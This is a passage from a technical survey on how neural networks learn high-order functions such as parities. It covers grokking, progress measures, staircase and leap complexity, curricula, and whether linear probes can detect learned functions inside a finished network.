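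In this example, the error rate stays flat, but the average correlation loss, −v³, falls from the start. Whether training appears to have stalled can therefore depend on the metric. Some networks also show no plateau in error. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, wide two-layer networks with a polynomial activation function reduced their error from the beginning.

### Grokking and modular addition

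The networks in most of these experiments received fresh examples at every step. If the training set is fixed, a network can reach a low training loss early, while its loss on held-out test examples stays high and falls only much later. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking in 2022. Barak and colleagues observed it on sparse parities when they trained a network of 100 neurons on a small sample with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Too much weight decay prevented the network from learning.

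The best-known progress measures come from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. With 2 in place of 113, the task is XOR, and in both cases one number alone gives no information about the answer. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

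Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network computes the answer. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. For a frequency w, it holds the sine and cosine of wa and wb and combines them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The network then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct one. It does this for five frequencies w. Removing any of the five from its output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

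This knowledge led to two measures that Nanda and colleagues could apply to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are missing. Together they divide training into three phases:

| Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted and excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
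| 0–1,400 | training loss falls, test loss stays high | restricted stays high, excluded falls | the network memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | both flat | restricted starts to fall, excluded rises | the rotation algorithm forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | test loss drops | restricted keeps falling, excluded levels off | weight decay removes the memorised solution |

The rise in excluded loss shows that the network had come to rely on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. The new mechanism had been forming for about 8,000 epochs by the time test accuracy jumped. Grokking on this task required weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

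### Representation and readout

A network's final layer is usually a linear readout, which turns the last hidden layer's activations into a score for each possible answer. The hidden layer can contain useful features before the readout uses them well, and several recent experiments measure the features and the readout separately.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) studied addition modulo 31 in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 before training 20 new networks. Within that window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

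Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new linear readout to the hidden activations at intervals, using only the training pairs. This readout passed 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Such a readout is a linear probe, so in this case low-order inspection of the activations could detect the new ability well before it appeared in the network's answers.

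The training method makes this outcome more likely than usual because it takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss is flat. The proofs also require specially constructed starting weights, although the experiments used ordinary random ones.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) compared more tasks: modular addition, combining permutations of five objects, and the parity of three bits among 40. They measured the quality of a representation by its critical dimension. This is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary still separates the classes at least half the time after the activations are projected onto a random subspace. A lower value means the classes are more robustly separated.

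In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension started to fall before test accuracy rose. Roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training inputs, and 5 to 50% on test inputs, happened before that rise. The 5% figure is weak evidence of early progress, since the other 95% of the fall came once test accuracy was already rising. Meanwhile, updates to the readout favoured the training examples over the test examples, and this bias was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout training while the readout adapts quickly to the training set.

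They also found a plateau during which the representation got worse, so a long plateau alone is not evidence of hidden progress. In an earlier demonstration of grokking on images of handwritten digits, the researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Final test accuracy was about 80%, compared with the nearly 98% that a standard classifier can reach on the same task. Before test accuracy rose, a linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased. Both the delay and these signs of damage disappeared under normal training.

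### Plateaus in small transformers

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for changes that might be common to many tasks. Their main example is a transformer with a single attention layer, the part that determines how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. It receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and must copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Knowing one number in a pair rules out only one of the 17 possible values of the sum. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so memorisation could not explain the plateau.

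The network quickly learned the easy part, copying the first number, but its other outputs were repetitive. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and the hidden states at different positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but repetition and similarity both decreased, and the share of attention on the positions needed for each answer rose.

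Gopalani and Hu then altered the network to test whether attention was the bottleneck. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they gave a new network the attention weights and input embeddings of a trained one, the remaining layers learned quickly, with no significant plateau. Giving it the trained network's later layers instead did not help. These experiments are better evidence for a bottleneck in attention than a correlation between attention and later success, because changing the attention changed how long learning took.

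The same early similarity appears in real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, average cosine similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start of training to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements show that the degenerate state occurs in larger models, but not that those models were slowly building high-order features at the time.

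### Transitions hidden by the average loss

A language model learns many things at once, so its average loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each of them abruptly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for separating these abrupt changes. POLCA breaks down each change in loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space.

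If the weights move a distance d along some direction between two saved checkpoints, and the slope of one example's loss in that direction is g, the movement changes that example's loss by approximately g × d. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and sums the changes over training. An example's loss might fall by 0.3 along one direction and rise by 0.3 along another, leaving its total unchanged. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and drop any along which the average loss does not fall over all of training. They then group examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

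Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require a carry from the previous column. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group. The purest group reached 97% with POLCA and 79% with an earlier method that divides the loss weight by weight. They also counted groups whose sharpest change came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. These made up 35.5% of the POLCA groups, 1.9% of the groups from the earlier method and none of the groups from ordinary loss curves.

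The purity figures are somewhat biased towards POLCA, because it regroups the examples for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one very pure group. A carry is also not a purely high-order function, since one digit alone can help predict it. In the units column, if the digits are random, a 9 in one number leads to a carry 90% of the time and a 0 never does. The experiment shows that an average can hide abrupt learning, whatever the order of the function being learned.

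Kangaslahti and colleagues started with 30 directions in a 40-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia and kept 26. Of these, 22 had at least one group that the researchers could describe with a simple grammatical pattern. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Many of these groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. The researchers chose the final descriptions partly by hand. They have not applied the method to large models, where finding the directions and saving enough checkpoints would take a lot of compute and storage.

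Some transitions are large enough to show in the average loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Its loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words. Accuracy on a grammar test rose shortly afterwards. When the researchers penalized this kind of attention during training, that rise did not occur, which suggests that the grammatical ability depended on the attention pattern. Because the internal change came with a visible fall in the loss, detecting it would have given little advance warning.

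### Could these measures serve as alarms?

A measure can work as an alarm only if someone who does not know what the network is about to learn can compute it during training. Many progress measures do not meet this requirement. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then compute them for earlier checkpoints. The next table lists what each measure requires.

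| Measure | Requirement, besides the current network | Usable before the solution is known? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight movement | the starting weights | yes |
| Restricted and excluded loss | the frequencies that the finished network uses | no |
| Attention on the correct positions | the correct attention pattern | no |
| Repetition and similarity of hidden states | nothing | yes |
| Critical dimension | examples labelled with the right answer | yes |
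| Accuracy of a new readout | labelled training and held-out examples | yes |
| Grammatical attention | sentences with annotated grammar | yes |
| POLCA | checkpoints from the whole of training | no |

Even the usable measures often depended on knowing the answer beforehand. Barak and colleagues chose weight movement because their analysis had shown how the gradient reveals the relevant bits. Chen and colleagues looked for grammatical attention because others had found it in fully trained models. Measures that require labels can detect progress only on a task the researcher has thought to test. Researchers can measure repetition and similarity without choosing a task first, but a fall in them does not show what the network is learning.

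In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted two established kinds of measure, from Nanda and colleagues and from Barak and colleagues, to check whether they carry over to a new task. The network received two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and had to decide whether one was even and the other odd, which is an XOR of two hidden bits, one for each number. They applied the adapted measures to four runs that showed clear grokking.

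Almost no advance signal preceded the drop in test loss. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, after a plateau lasting thousands of epochs. The total distance moved by the weights levelled off early in training. The strength of the XOR feature in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until test performance improved. Four runs on one task are too few to tell how often such measures fail, but they show that a measure that works on one parity-like problem can fail on another.

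Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by disturbing the training. They copied the network at many points on the plateau, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. Early in the plateau, the size of the disturbance had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later, larger increases consistently brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. It also appeared before visible generalisation on a sparse parity task with three relevant bits among 50 and on modular addition. But Lin and Wang had to train each copy until it generalised to see the pattern, so the method could not have given a warning at the time. They trained 239,260 copies across the three tasks.

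A useful alarm would also have to distinguish plateaus that end from those that don't. Of the 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang first trained on the even-or-odd task, only 177 finished with a test accuracy of at least 95%. They took the runs for their main analysis from 105 of these that had a long plateau and a clear, rapid rise. This selection suits a study of how grokking happens, but it leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, which changed smoothly before the jump in test accuracy, gave no threshold for predicting when it would come.

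## When does training data make high-order functions easier to learn?

A high-order function is much easier to learn when the training data also contains simpler signals about the same variables. The target may include lower-order terms, the inputs may be biased or correlated, or the examples may show intermediate steps. Gradient descent can then find some of the relevant variables with little computation and use them to find the rest. These signals usually leave patterns in the data that an inspector can detect too. But if the signals came from a curriculum, which presents easier examples first, the patterns may exist only in the earlier training data.

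### Staircases

Suppose the inputs are n fair, independent bits, and compare two targets that depend on the same three of them:

f = x₁x₂x₃

g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The target f is a pure parity. The target g adds lower-order terms to the same parity, each with one more variable than the last, and takes the values ±1 and ±3.

A single neuron shows why this matters. Let its output be σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth activation function and all the weights w start at zero. Under the correlation loss, gradient descent changes weight i at a rate equal to the average of the target times xᵢ times σ′(w·x), where σ′ is the slope of σ. If σ is the exponential function, then for small weights

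σ′(w·x) ≈ 1 + (w·x) + ½(w·x)².

With g as the target, w₁ grows immediately because x₁ is correlated with g. Neither x₂ nor x₃ is, so their weights stay at zero at first. Once w₁ has grown, w·x contains the term w₁x₁. Multiplying that by x₂ gives w₁x₁x₂, which is correlated with g, so w₂ starts to grow. The squared part then contains w₁w₂x₁x₂. Multiplying that by x₃ gives a term that is also correlated with g, so w₃ starts to grow.

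| Weight | Rate of growth | Size at time t | Size at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | t | 0.5 |
| w₂ | w₁ | t²/2 | 0.125 |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | t⁴/8 | 0.008 |

The table includes only the largest terms, so it describes only the start of training. Irrelevant weights stay at zero because every term in an irrelevant weight's rate contains that weight as a factor.

With f as the target, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at zero, none of them moves. Random starting weights are typically about 1/√n in size. For n = 10,000, each weight is about 0.01 and each rate is about 0.0001, compared with a rate of 1 for w₁ under g.

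Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which targets a network can build up in this way. A target has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each introduces at most one new variable. The target g has this property, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, whose last term has order four but introduces no new variable. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lacks it, because x₂ and x₃ first appear in the same term.

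Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning from a number of examples proportional to n. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on each example once, in the mean-field regime, where the network is wide and its training closely follows a smooth average path. The inputs must be fair, independent bits, and the number of relevant bits must stay fixed as n grows. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weights on x₂ and x₃ start at zero in the limit of large n. Each grows only in proportion to the other, so both stay at zero.

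The property is only nearly sufficient because some symmetric targets fail. For example, the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ is unchanged when x₁ is swapped with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. Training gives the swapped variables equal weights, so the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃. Almost every other choice of coefficients avoids such failures. The main theorem uses an impractical activation function, a polynomial of degree about 17 million for three relevant bits. Plain staircases such as g need only mild conditions on the activation function.

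The same structure helps an inspector who checks one variable at a time. Over the whole dataset, x₁ is the only single bit correlated with g. Among the examples with x₁ = +1, g equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ is correlated with g. Among those that also have x₂ = +1, g equals 2 + x₃. With n = 100, this search takes 297 tests, while checking every triple takes 161,700.

Regression trees, a standard statistical method, split data in this way. According to *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024), a tree can learn a merged staircase of s relevant bits from on the order of 2^s·log n examples, fewer than a two-layer network needs. For targets without the merged-staircase property, the number of examples a tree needs grows exponentially with n.

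### Leap complexity

Many targets fall between a staircase and a pure parity. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, describe them by their leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Merged staircases have leap 1, and a parity of k bits has leap k. An easy term can lower the leap only if it shares variables with the harder ones, so x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ has leap 3, the same as x₂x₃x₄ alone.

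Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, when every training step uses a fresh example, learning a target of leap L takes about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps if L = 1. The next table applies this estimate, without constants or logarithmic factors, to three targets that all contain the parity of six bits.

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10,000,000,000 |
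| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n | 100 |

A method that only adjusts the weights on fixed features would need about n⁶ examples for each of the three.

The proofs cover much less than the conjecture. They concern certain products of Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network with limited weight sizes, whose layers train one after the other. For fair bits, Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound of about n^L, but only for algorithms that learn from noisy correlations between the target and functions of the input.

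They also trained an ordinary two-layer network of 300 neurons on 100 bits. The target had four terms, which added one, four, four and five new variables. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each large leap. This illustrates the sequence, but the experiment used only one input size, so it cannot confirm the exponents.

The conjecture assumes that the network never sees an example twice. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) finds that repeating data lets two-layer networks learn a wider class of functions quickly, although the sign of a product of three Gaussian inputs remains hard to learn. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) argues that the choice of loss and learning rate can also let networks learn more than correlations alone allow.

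Repetition can help transformers too. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained them on parities of about half the input bits. With a fixed number of updates, adding distinct examples sometimes lowered final accuracy because it slowed training. The effect shrank but remained when the number of updates grew with the dataset.

### Biased and correlated inputs

A parity is hardest to learn when its bits are fair and independent. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ agree 75% of the time, so their product averages 0.5. Multiplying the label x₁x₂x₃ by x₃ leaves x₁x₂, so x₃ alone has a correlation of 0.5 with the label.

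Biased bits have a similar effect. If each bit is independently +1 with probability 75% and −1 otherwise, its average is 0.5, and a three-bit parity averages 0.125. Multiplying the parity by one of its own bits leaves the product of the other two, which averages 0.25. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of four bits, which averages 0.0625, as expected for unrelated variables. The difference of 0.1875 makes it possible to identify each relevant bit individually.

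High-order functions are usually easier to learn when the input bits are biased. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) considers functions of k unknown bits when every bit has the same bias. For all but finitely many values of the bias, the learning time is a polynomial in n whose exponent doesn't grow with k. But the signal can still be weak. For a parity of ten bits with the bias above, the difference is only 0.0015.

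### Hidden factors in higher moments

Unlabeled inputs can also contain high-order structure. Székely, Bardone and colleagues compared two sources of inputs in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*. Each input was a list of n numbers. One source was pure Gaussian noise. The other differed in a single hidden direction, along which the values tended to cluster around two points instead of following a bell curve.

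The researchers rescaled the inputs so that both sources had the same averages and pairwise correlations. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most, therefore could not distinguish the sources. The sources differed only in higher moments, which are averages of products of more than two values.

With unlimited computing power, a number of examples proportional to n is enough to tell the sources apart. Efficient algorithms need about n² examples, if a widely used conjecture holds. Neural networks in the experiments also needed about n², but with that many examples, networks whose hidden layer stayed at its random starting weights did no better than guessing.

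In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) added a second direction, u, to inputs with a direction v that shows only in higher moments. The inputs vary more along u, so PCA can find it. Each example has one hidden factor that sets its position along u and another that sets its position along v. When the factors are independent, a single neuron needs about n³ fresh examples to find v. When they are positively correlated, about n·log²n examples are enough to find both directions.

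At the start of training, the neuron's weights overlap with each direction by only about 1/√n. When the factors are independent, the slope that pulls the weights towards v is proportional to the cube of their overlap with v. Correlation between the factors adds a term proportional to the weights' overlap with u. For n = 10,000, the cube is about 0.000001 and the added term is about 0.01, ignoring constants.

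This correlation also makes v partly visible to PCA. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) avoided this by making the factors dependent but uncorrelated. For instance, the factor for v could be +1 when the factor for u is far from zero in either direction, and −1 when it is close to zero. The factors are then uncorrelated, but the square of the factor for u is correlated with the factor for v.

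In this case, PCA finds u but misses v, as does a linear autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input using only weighted sums. An autoencoder with one nonlinear hidden unit can find both directions from a number of examples proportional to n, provided its activation function suits the dependence between the two factors. A ReLU can find v if the square of u's factor is correlated with v's factor, but not if the dependence first appears in the cube. The S-shaped function tanh can find v in the cubic case but not in the squared case.

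The nonlinear autoencoder found more of the structure than the linear one but reconstructed new inputs less accurately. Someone choosing between them by test loss would pick the linear autoencoder, which missed v.

Pairwise correlations alone do not reveal v, but an inspector could still find it with little computation by using them as a first step. After locating u with PCA, the inspector could weight each input by the square of its component along u and average the results. In the example above, that average points towards v.

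It is less clear how often real data helps in this way. Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The loss fell smoothly, as it did in their model with correlated factors, without the long plateaus that independent factors produce. This result fits their explanation but does not establish it.

### Worked intermediate steps

Training examples can also make a parity easier to learn by showing how to compute it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) splits a parity into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight relevant bits, multiplying them in pairs gives four results, multiplying those in pairs gives two more, and the product of those two is the answer. A simplified one-layer transformer learns to produce all seven results in order. This models chain of thought, in which a language model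 writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

If the network receives the correct earlier results while it learns each new one, it can learn any such parity in a single gradient update. At first, the network gives all earlier values equal attention, and its next layer roughly squares their average. The square contains the product of every pair of values. Only one of these products correlates with the next result, so the gradient raises the attention on that pair.

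If the network has to build on its own earlier outputs instead, it needs a logarithmic number of updates and extra data for checking its steps. Kim and Suzuki prove that, without any intermediate results, gradient methods cannot efficiently learn parities of a fixed fraction of the bits if an adversary may choose small errors in the gradients. The comparison somewhat favors chain of thought, because they designed the network for this task. A fixed function in the network turns the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find the right positions.

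Pairwise correlations would not reveal the worked steps, because each result is the XOR of two earlier values. An inspector would have to test pairs of earlier values against each later value. With 16 input bits, there are 120 candidate pairs for the first result and 12,870 candidate sets of eight bits for the final answer.

### Pseudorandom numbers

Pseudorandom number generators are a harder case, because their designers try to remove every pattern that statistical tests look for. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers to predict permuted congruential generators (PCGs), a family that includes the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. A PCG has a hidden state s, which it updates by the rule

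s → (a·s + c) mod m,

and it scrambles the state to produce each output. In the version that Tao and Barkeshli studied most, with m = 2¹⁶, the state has 16 bits. The generator XORs the upper eight bits with the lower eight, then rotates the result by an amount that depends on the top few bits of the state. Each output bit is therefore the XOR of two hidden bits, and other hidden bits determine which two.

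The transformers had up to 52 million parameters. Every training sequence came from a generator with a different combination of a and c, and the test sequences used values of both that were absent from training. The transformers therefore had to infer each new generator's behavior from the earlier numbers in the sequence.

With m = 2¹⁶, networks trained on one type of generator predicted the next number almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers. A network trained on several types together exceeded 90% accuracy after seeing 512. Tao and Barkeshli then varied m from 2¹⁴ to 2²² and found that networks needed to see about ½√m numbers to reach 90% accuracy, or 128 at m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 at m = 2²².

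The network also learned to predict a simpler truncated generator, which outputs the top bits of the state without scrambling them. Even when the generator output only one bit at a time, with m = 2¹⁶, the network predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

Training on larger generators stalled without easier examples. At m = 2²⁰, a network trained from random weights reached only 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Tao and Barkeshli then started from the weights of a network trained at m = 2¹⁸ and mixed in sequences from that smaller generator, reducing their share of the data from 1% to zero over the first 50,000 steps. Accuracy reached 97%, and a similar procedure at m = 2²² gave 93%.

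Most of the improvement came from starting with trained weights. Mixing in easier sequences alone only partly relieved the stall. The trained networks grouped numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, and the same grouping appeared at larger m, which may be why the weights transferred so well. Longer training might also have succeeded without easier data, so the experiment shows only that such data saved a lot of computation.

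These results are a limited warning for auditors who rely on standard statistical tests. PCGs are designed to pass BigCrush, a demanding collection of randomness tests, but they pass it only with a state of about 49 bits or more. The largest state in these experiments had 22 bits, so the transformers did not learn data known to pass BigCrush. A 22-bit generator repeats itself after about four million outputs, which a long enough sample would reveal. However, the training data for 22-bit generators consisted of about four million sequences of only 1,280 numbers each, all from different generators. An auditor who tested each sequence separately would have much less data for each test.

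The data also contained patterns that a more specific test might find. The kth-lowest bit of the generator's hidden state repeats every 2^k steps, and the networks' accuracy jumped at positions that were powers of two, which suggests that the networks used such regularities. An inspector who knew the type of generator could also identify its parameters by brute force, which Tao and Barkeshli estimate would take about 4 × 10¹² operations at m = 2¹⁶.

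Passing standard tests therefore rules out only the patterns those tests cover, and a network may learn others. The results are not evidence that transformers can predict the generators people use. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, for which the ½√m rule implies a context of about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

### Traces in earlier data

A curriculum can make low-order traces hard to find in the full dataset. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studied parities on a mixture of uniformly random inputs and a small fraction of inputs whose bits were mostly +1. In these biased inputs, each relevant bit correlates with the parity on its own, as shown above.

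When the biased inputs come first, a two-layer network can learn any parity of a fixed number of bits in about n steps. If the inputs come in random order and fewer than one in n⁴ is biased, networks of similar size need at least about n² steps for parities of six or more bits. The n² lower bound applies only to training with noisy gradients. The n-step result also covers ordinary gradients, but its proof uses a special loss and trains one layer at a time. In experiments, Abbe and colleagues found that putting biased inputs first had a similar advantage in more ordinary settings.

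An auditor who has all the data can recover the trace by counting the −1s in each input to identify the biased inputs, then examining them separately. Suppose the label is a parity of six bits, 1% of the inputs are biased, and the bits in those inputs average 0.5. Among the biased inputs, the label times a relevant bit averages 0.031, which equals the sampling noise for about 1,000 examples. Collecting that many biased inputs takes about 100,000 examples in total. In the pooled data, the average is only 0.0003, so the auditor would need about 10 million examples.

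Sorting the data cannot help if the data no longer contains the trace. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied distillation, in which a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher, on the parity of six bits among 100. The teacher needed about ten million steps to learn this function. Midway through the sudden rise in its accuracy, its outputs were correlated with each of the six relevant bits separately, but these correlations faded as its outputs approached the true parity.

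A student reached 100% accuracy after training on this intermediate version of the teacher for a million steps and then on the final version. Students that started with a version from the beginning or end of the rise did not reach 100%. Panigrahi and colleagues also proved, for a simplified training procedure, that the intermediate version reduces the number of examples a student needs, whereas learning only from the final teacher takes as many examples as learning from the true labels. An auditor who saw only the final teacher's outputs would find almost no low-order correlations, even though such correlations had guided the student to the solution.

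A model can also benefit from easier data used to train earlier models, if it inherits their weights. Tao and Barkeshli's network for m = 2²² was trained only on data from that generator in its last 25,000 steps. It had started from the weights of the 2²⁰ network, which had started from those of the 2¹⁸ network. To find all the easier examples that contributed to the final model, an auditor would need the training data for all three.

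## Can a learned high-order function be seen inside the finished network?

A learned high-order function can usually be seen inside the finished network, if the inspector looks in the right layer. The last layer of most networks computes a weighted sum of activations, just as a linear probe does. A network that outputs a high-order function must therefore first represent it in a form that a weighted sum can use, even if simple tests find no trace of it in the data or in earlier layers. This reasoning doesn't cover features that only a later nonlinear step uses. Other features are readable in principle but account for so little of the variation in the activations that common methods miss them.

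### The XOR network, step by step

The two-neuron XOR network from the first section adds the bits to get s = x₁ + x₂, applies a ReLU to s and to −s to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs h₁ + h₂ − 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | s | s² | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

Before the ReLU, s is either 2 or −2 when the label is +1, and 0 when the label is −1. The average of s is zero for both labels, so s has no correlation with the label. A linear probe on s and −s therefore has an AUC of 0.5. But the label equals s²/2 − 1, so a probe that can square s predicts the label perfectly.

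After the ReLU, h₁ has a correlation of 0.58 with the label, as noted earlier. Its Fourier expansion shows why:

h₁ = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

The last term is half the label. The three terms that vary are equally large and uncorrelated, so the label accounts for a third of the neuron's variance, and its correlation with the neuron is √(1/3). The expansion of h₂ is the same except that x₁ and x₂ have minus signs. Adding the neurons cancels the single bits and leaves 1 + x₁x₂, so a linear probe on both neurons recovers the label perfectly, although a linear probe applied before the nonlinearity can't detect it.

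For larger parities, single neurons are less informative. With four bits and s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, a network can compute the parity as

1 − ReLU(s + 4) + 2ReLU(s + 2) − 2ReLU(s) + 2ReLU(s − 2).

None of these four neurons correlates with the label above 0.26 in absolute value. In the corresponding network of ten neurons for ten bits, the highest correlation is 0.09. A linear probe on the whole layer still predicts the label perfectly in both networks, because its weights can cancel everything except the parity. A search that correlates one neuron at a time with the label could easily miss the parity.

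An inspector may also look for intermediate results that do not exist. One way to compute a four-bit parity is to find x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and multiply them. The network above does not do this. Its neurons depend only on the sum of the bits, so no probe, however flexible, can use them to predict x₁x₂ with more than 62.5% accuracy. An inspector who failed to find x₁x₂ would be right that it is absent, but could not tell from this whether the network computes the four-bit parity.

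### Relevant inputs in the weights

If the XOR network had 48 extra irrelevant inputs with weights of zero, the two relevant inputs would stand out by their weights alone. If each irrelevant input instead has a weight of ε in the sum s, while x₁ and x₂ keep weights of 1, the irrelevant inputs add noise with a typical size of 6.9ε. When the two relevant bits differ, the network gives the wrong answer if the noise exceeds 1 in either direction. When they agree, noise of more than 1 in the direction opposite to their sum usually causes an error. For 99% accuracy, ε can be at most about 0.06, so the relevant weights must be roughly 17 times as large as the others.

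This calculation applies to one small design. A wide network can tolerate larger irrelevant weights if the errors they cause in different neurons cancel. Still, the experiments by Barak and colleagues described earlier showed the same pattern, with the loss falling only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. Weight decay should widen the gap between the two groups, because the loss gradient does not push the irrelevant weights back up.

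Large weights show which inputs matter, but not which function the network computes from them. A network that computes "both bits are +1" also has large weights on x₁ and x₂. But once the inspector knows that only four of 50 inputs matter, they need to try only 16 combinations of values.

Trained networks may also contain leftovers from earlier in training. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Merrill and colleagues of networks that grokked sparse parity. Before the transition, a large group of neurons determined the network's answers. Around the transition, the weights of a much smaller group grew rapidly while most other neurons decayed. The small group alone could then reproduce the full network's predictions. An inspector could find this group in the finished network by ranking neurons by weight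 size.

Xu and colleagues got a less clean result the same year with a noisy version of XOR, in which the inputs came from four clusters arranged in an XOR pattern and some training labels were wrong. According to Leon, the network first memorised all the labels, including the wrong ones, and performed near chance on new examples. It later reached near-optimal accuracy on new examples but still reproduced the wrong training labels. The finished network therefore contained both a general solution and memorised exceptions, which an inspector would have to separate.

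Leon also tested several changes to training on both tasks. Keeping each neuron's activity within a target range improved generalisation most, followed by removing connections during training. The second result fits the idea that the general solution uses few connections, but it does not show that the remaining weights always mark the right inputs.

Reading relevance from the weights works best in the first layer, where each weight multiplies an input with a known meaning. In later layers, the weights apply to activations, whose coordinates are partly arbitrary. A large weight there may only show that one quantity of unknown meaning affects another.

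### The linear readout argument

Many researchers expect the features a network uses to be linearly readable because later layers begin with weighted sums. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) states this expectation as a theorem about transformers. In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector of activations, and every layer adds its output to that vector. At the end, the network multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Attention layers also use matrix multiplication to move information between positions.

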